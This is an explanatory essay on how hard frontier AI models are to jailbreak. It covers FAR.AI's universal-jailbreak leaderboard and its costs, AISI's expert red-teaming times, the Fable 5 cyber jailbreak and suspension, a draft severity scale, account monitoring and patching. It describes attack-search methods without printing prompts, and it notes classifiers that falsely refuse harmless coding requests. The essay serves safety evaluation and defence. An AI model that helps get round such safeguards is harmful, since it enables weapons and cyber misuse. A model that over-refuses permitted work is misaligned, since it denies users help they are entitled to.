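If one request in 100,000 is harmful, catching all harmful requests instead of 95% would raise the share of correct flags only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting false alarms by 90% while still catching 95% of harmful requests would raise it to 16%. Companies can only estimate how many requests are harmful, because the most effective attacks go unflagged.

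A company can reasonably block a request on evidence as weak as a single flag, since a mistake denies the user only one answer. Banning the user on that evidence would be wrong about 98 times in 100.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

Companies test their own safeguards in different ways, so their results are hard to compare. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried the same attacks on models from four developers in June and July 2026. Their organisation, the research non-profit FAR.AI, collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources. Software combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500.

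Four of the five areas of harmful requests concerned weapons, and the fifth concerned cybersecurity. Each attack started with eight requests per area to limit the expense. Attacks that succeeded on at least half of these went on to 24 others, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full set of 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one area.

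| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, puts the cost for Grok 4.5 at $24 in cybersecurity, its weakest area. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If a universal jailbreak for either of the stronger models exists among the possible combinations, an attacker searching at random would probably spend more than that to find it.

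These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The search would cost more without it and less with experience, since 77% of the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. The prices also cover only finding a jailbreak, and once someone publishes a universal one, others can use it for free until the company blocks it.

The automated judges missed 24% of the successes that human reviewers recognised and wrongly counted 2% of the failures as successes. A 2% error rate could hardly raise a failed attack's measured success rate to 75%, so the counts of universal jailbreaks are more likely too low than too high. But the judges didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that the loss of ability under attack, which was large for Claude Opus 4, disappears as models become more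 capable.

The leaderboard also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, the kind that broke most of the defences Nasr's team tested. FAR.AI describes its test as a floor, so a model that passes may still be insecure. Failing shows that a model lacks protections that competitors already use.

#### Hours of expert work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a system. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. On one, an expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak for biological misuse. On the other, the expert had to develop a new one, which took over seven hours. By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

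Protection varies by subject as well as by model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms. Companies often build extra classifiers only for the subjects that worry them most. General ability does little to protect a model. It accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance in data from a public attack competition.

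In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder. Citing OpenAI's documentation, the security company Penligent reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. OpenAI blocked those specific attacks, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI had meanwhile spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time, about 80 years on a single chip, searching for jailbreaks automatically, Forkast reported.

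Yet GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks a few weeks later. OpenAI's fixes may partly explain this result, but the tests also differed. FAR.AI used fixed combinations of mostly known methods, while AISI's specialists could study each failure and try something new. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

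Six hours of work would probably stop someone who is merely curious. It would be a minor delay for someone planning months of laboratory work, but that person might not have an expert's skill, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

#### Newer models

Public results for the models of autumn 2026 are mostly benchmark scores, which are harder to interpret. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security company F5, gives Grok 4.7 a score of 93.31, just above Claude Opus 5 at 93.05. Grok 4.5 had been the cheapest to break of the four models FAR.AI tested. Grok's developer may have greatly improved the safeguards since then, or the score may reflect something other than the difficulty of finding a universal jailbreak.

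A new model may also improve in only one subject. Ten of the expert's biology attacks were universal on Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 resisted every biology attack but did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas. An average across all five areas would hide this difference. Cisco (2026), in a report on 15 proprietary models, recommends publishing success rates for each family of attacks with every release and manually reviewing any model whose rate differs by more than 15 percentage points between two testing regimes.

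### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. A report of this jailbreak led the US government to bar foreign nationals from using either model on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

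Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the jailbreak narrow and arguing that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all releases of leading models. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

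Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company (Fortune, 2026). The episode also affected other releases. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported that the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on future models and notify them of malicious activity.

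Claims on social media are harder to assess. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards soon after its launch, and that Anthropic disputed the claim. Both sides could be right about the same answers if they disagree about what the safeguards were supposed to block.

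#### How bad is a jailbreak?

Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers have a deliberate safety margin, so they also block many requests that are probably harmless. A small evasion may therefore unblock only requests within that margin. Anthropic says this happened in the Amazon case. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so more users ran into false refusals.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale of severity for cybersecurity jailbreaks, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on four things:

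- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, whatever its other scores. A trick that made the cooking assistant reveal a tax rate printed on every tax form would score 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

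The scale is still a draft, and its most important judgement, whether other tools could have done what the model did, is also the most open to dispute. A company whose model has just failed has reason to argue that they could.

### Planning for attacks that succeed

Like OpenAI, Anthropic expects some jailbreaks to succeed. It says it aims to make them either narrow or very hard to find, and to detect and stop those that succeed quickly. It keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attacks, a policy it says has real drawbacks for customer relationships. It also pays outside researchers for reports and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

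Account monitoring can detect attackers by counting flags that are weak evidence individually. Suppose a harmless user sends 100 requests, each with a 0.05% chance of a false flag. The chance of three or more flags is about one in 50,000. An attacker who sends 100 requests, each with a 5% chance of being flagged, has an 88% chance of three or more. (Cunningham and colleagues used the same 5% rate to separate genuine red-teamers from other people with access to the programme.) If one account in 10,000 belongs to such an attacker, about four in five accounts with three or more flags would belong to attackers. For single requests at the same base rate, only 16% of flags were correct.

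This calculation assumes that false flags are independent, but they are not. A security engineer or virologist asks borderline questions all day and could collect three flags in a morning. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts. A company therefore needs to check what the flagged requests have in common, and preferably have a person review them, before it bans anyone.

Bans make jailbreaks harder to discover, but bounty programmes don't measure this effect because invited testers can trigger the classifier repeatedly without losing access. Testers sent the final Constitutional Classifiers system about 114 queries an hour. An outsider searching at that rate would probably need a steady supply of new accounts. How much this slows determined attackers is largely unknown, because companies see which accounts they ban but not always where the owners go next. A ban from one company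 also matters little if an attacker can jailbreak another company's model for $58.

Patching has clearer effects, but they are narrow. Anthropic's new classifier stopped nearly all uses of the Amazon technique. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. With GPT-5.6, AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in each round of testing. Timm and colleagues rewrote published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording but not the underlying method. A patch can therefore make one jailbreak useless, which matters most if many people share it, but leave related ones to be found.

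Fast patching also requires the company to control the model. The developer of a model with published weights cannot repair the copies that users have already downloaded. AISI therefore expects strong safeguards on the leading models to delay misuse more than prevent it, giving defenders time to prepare before similar abilities become cheap and widely available. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones.
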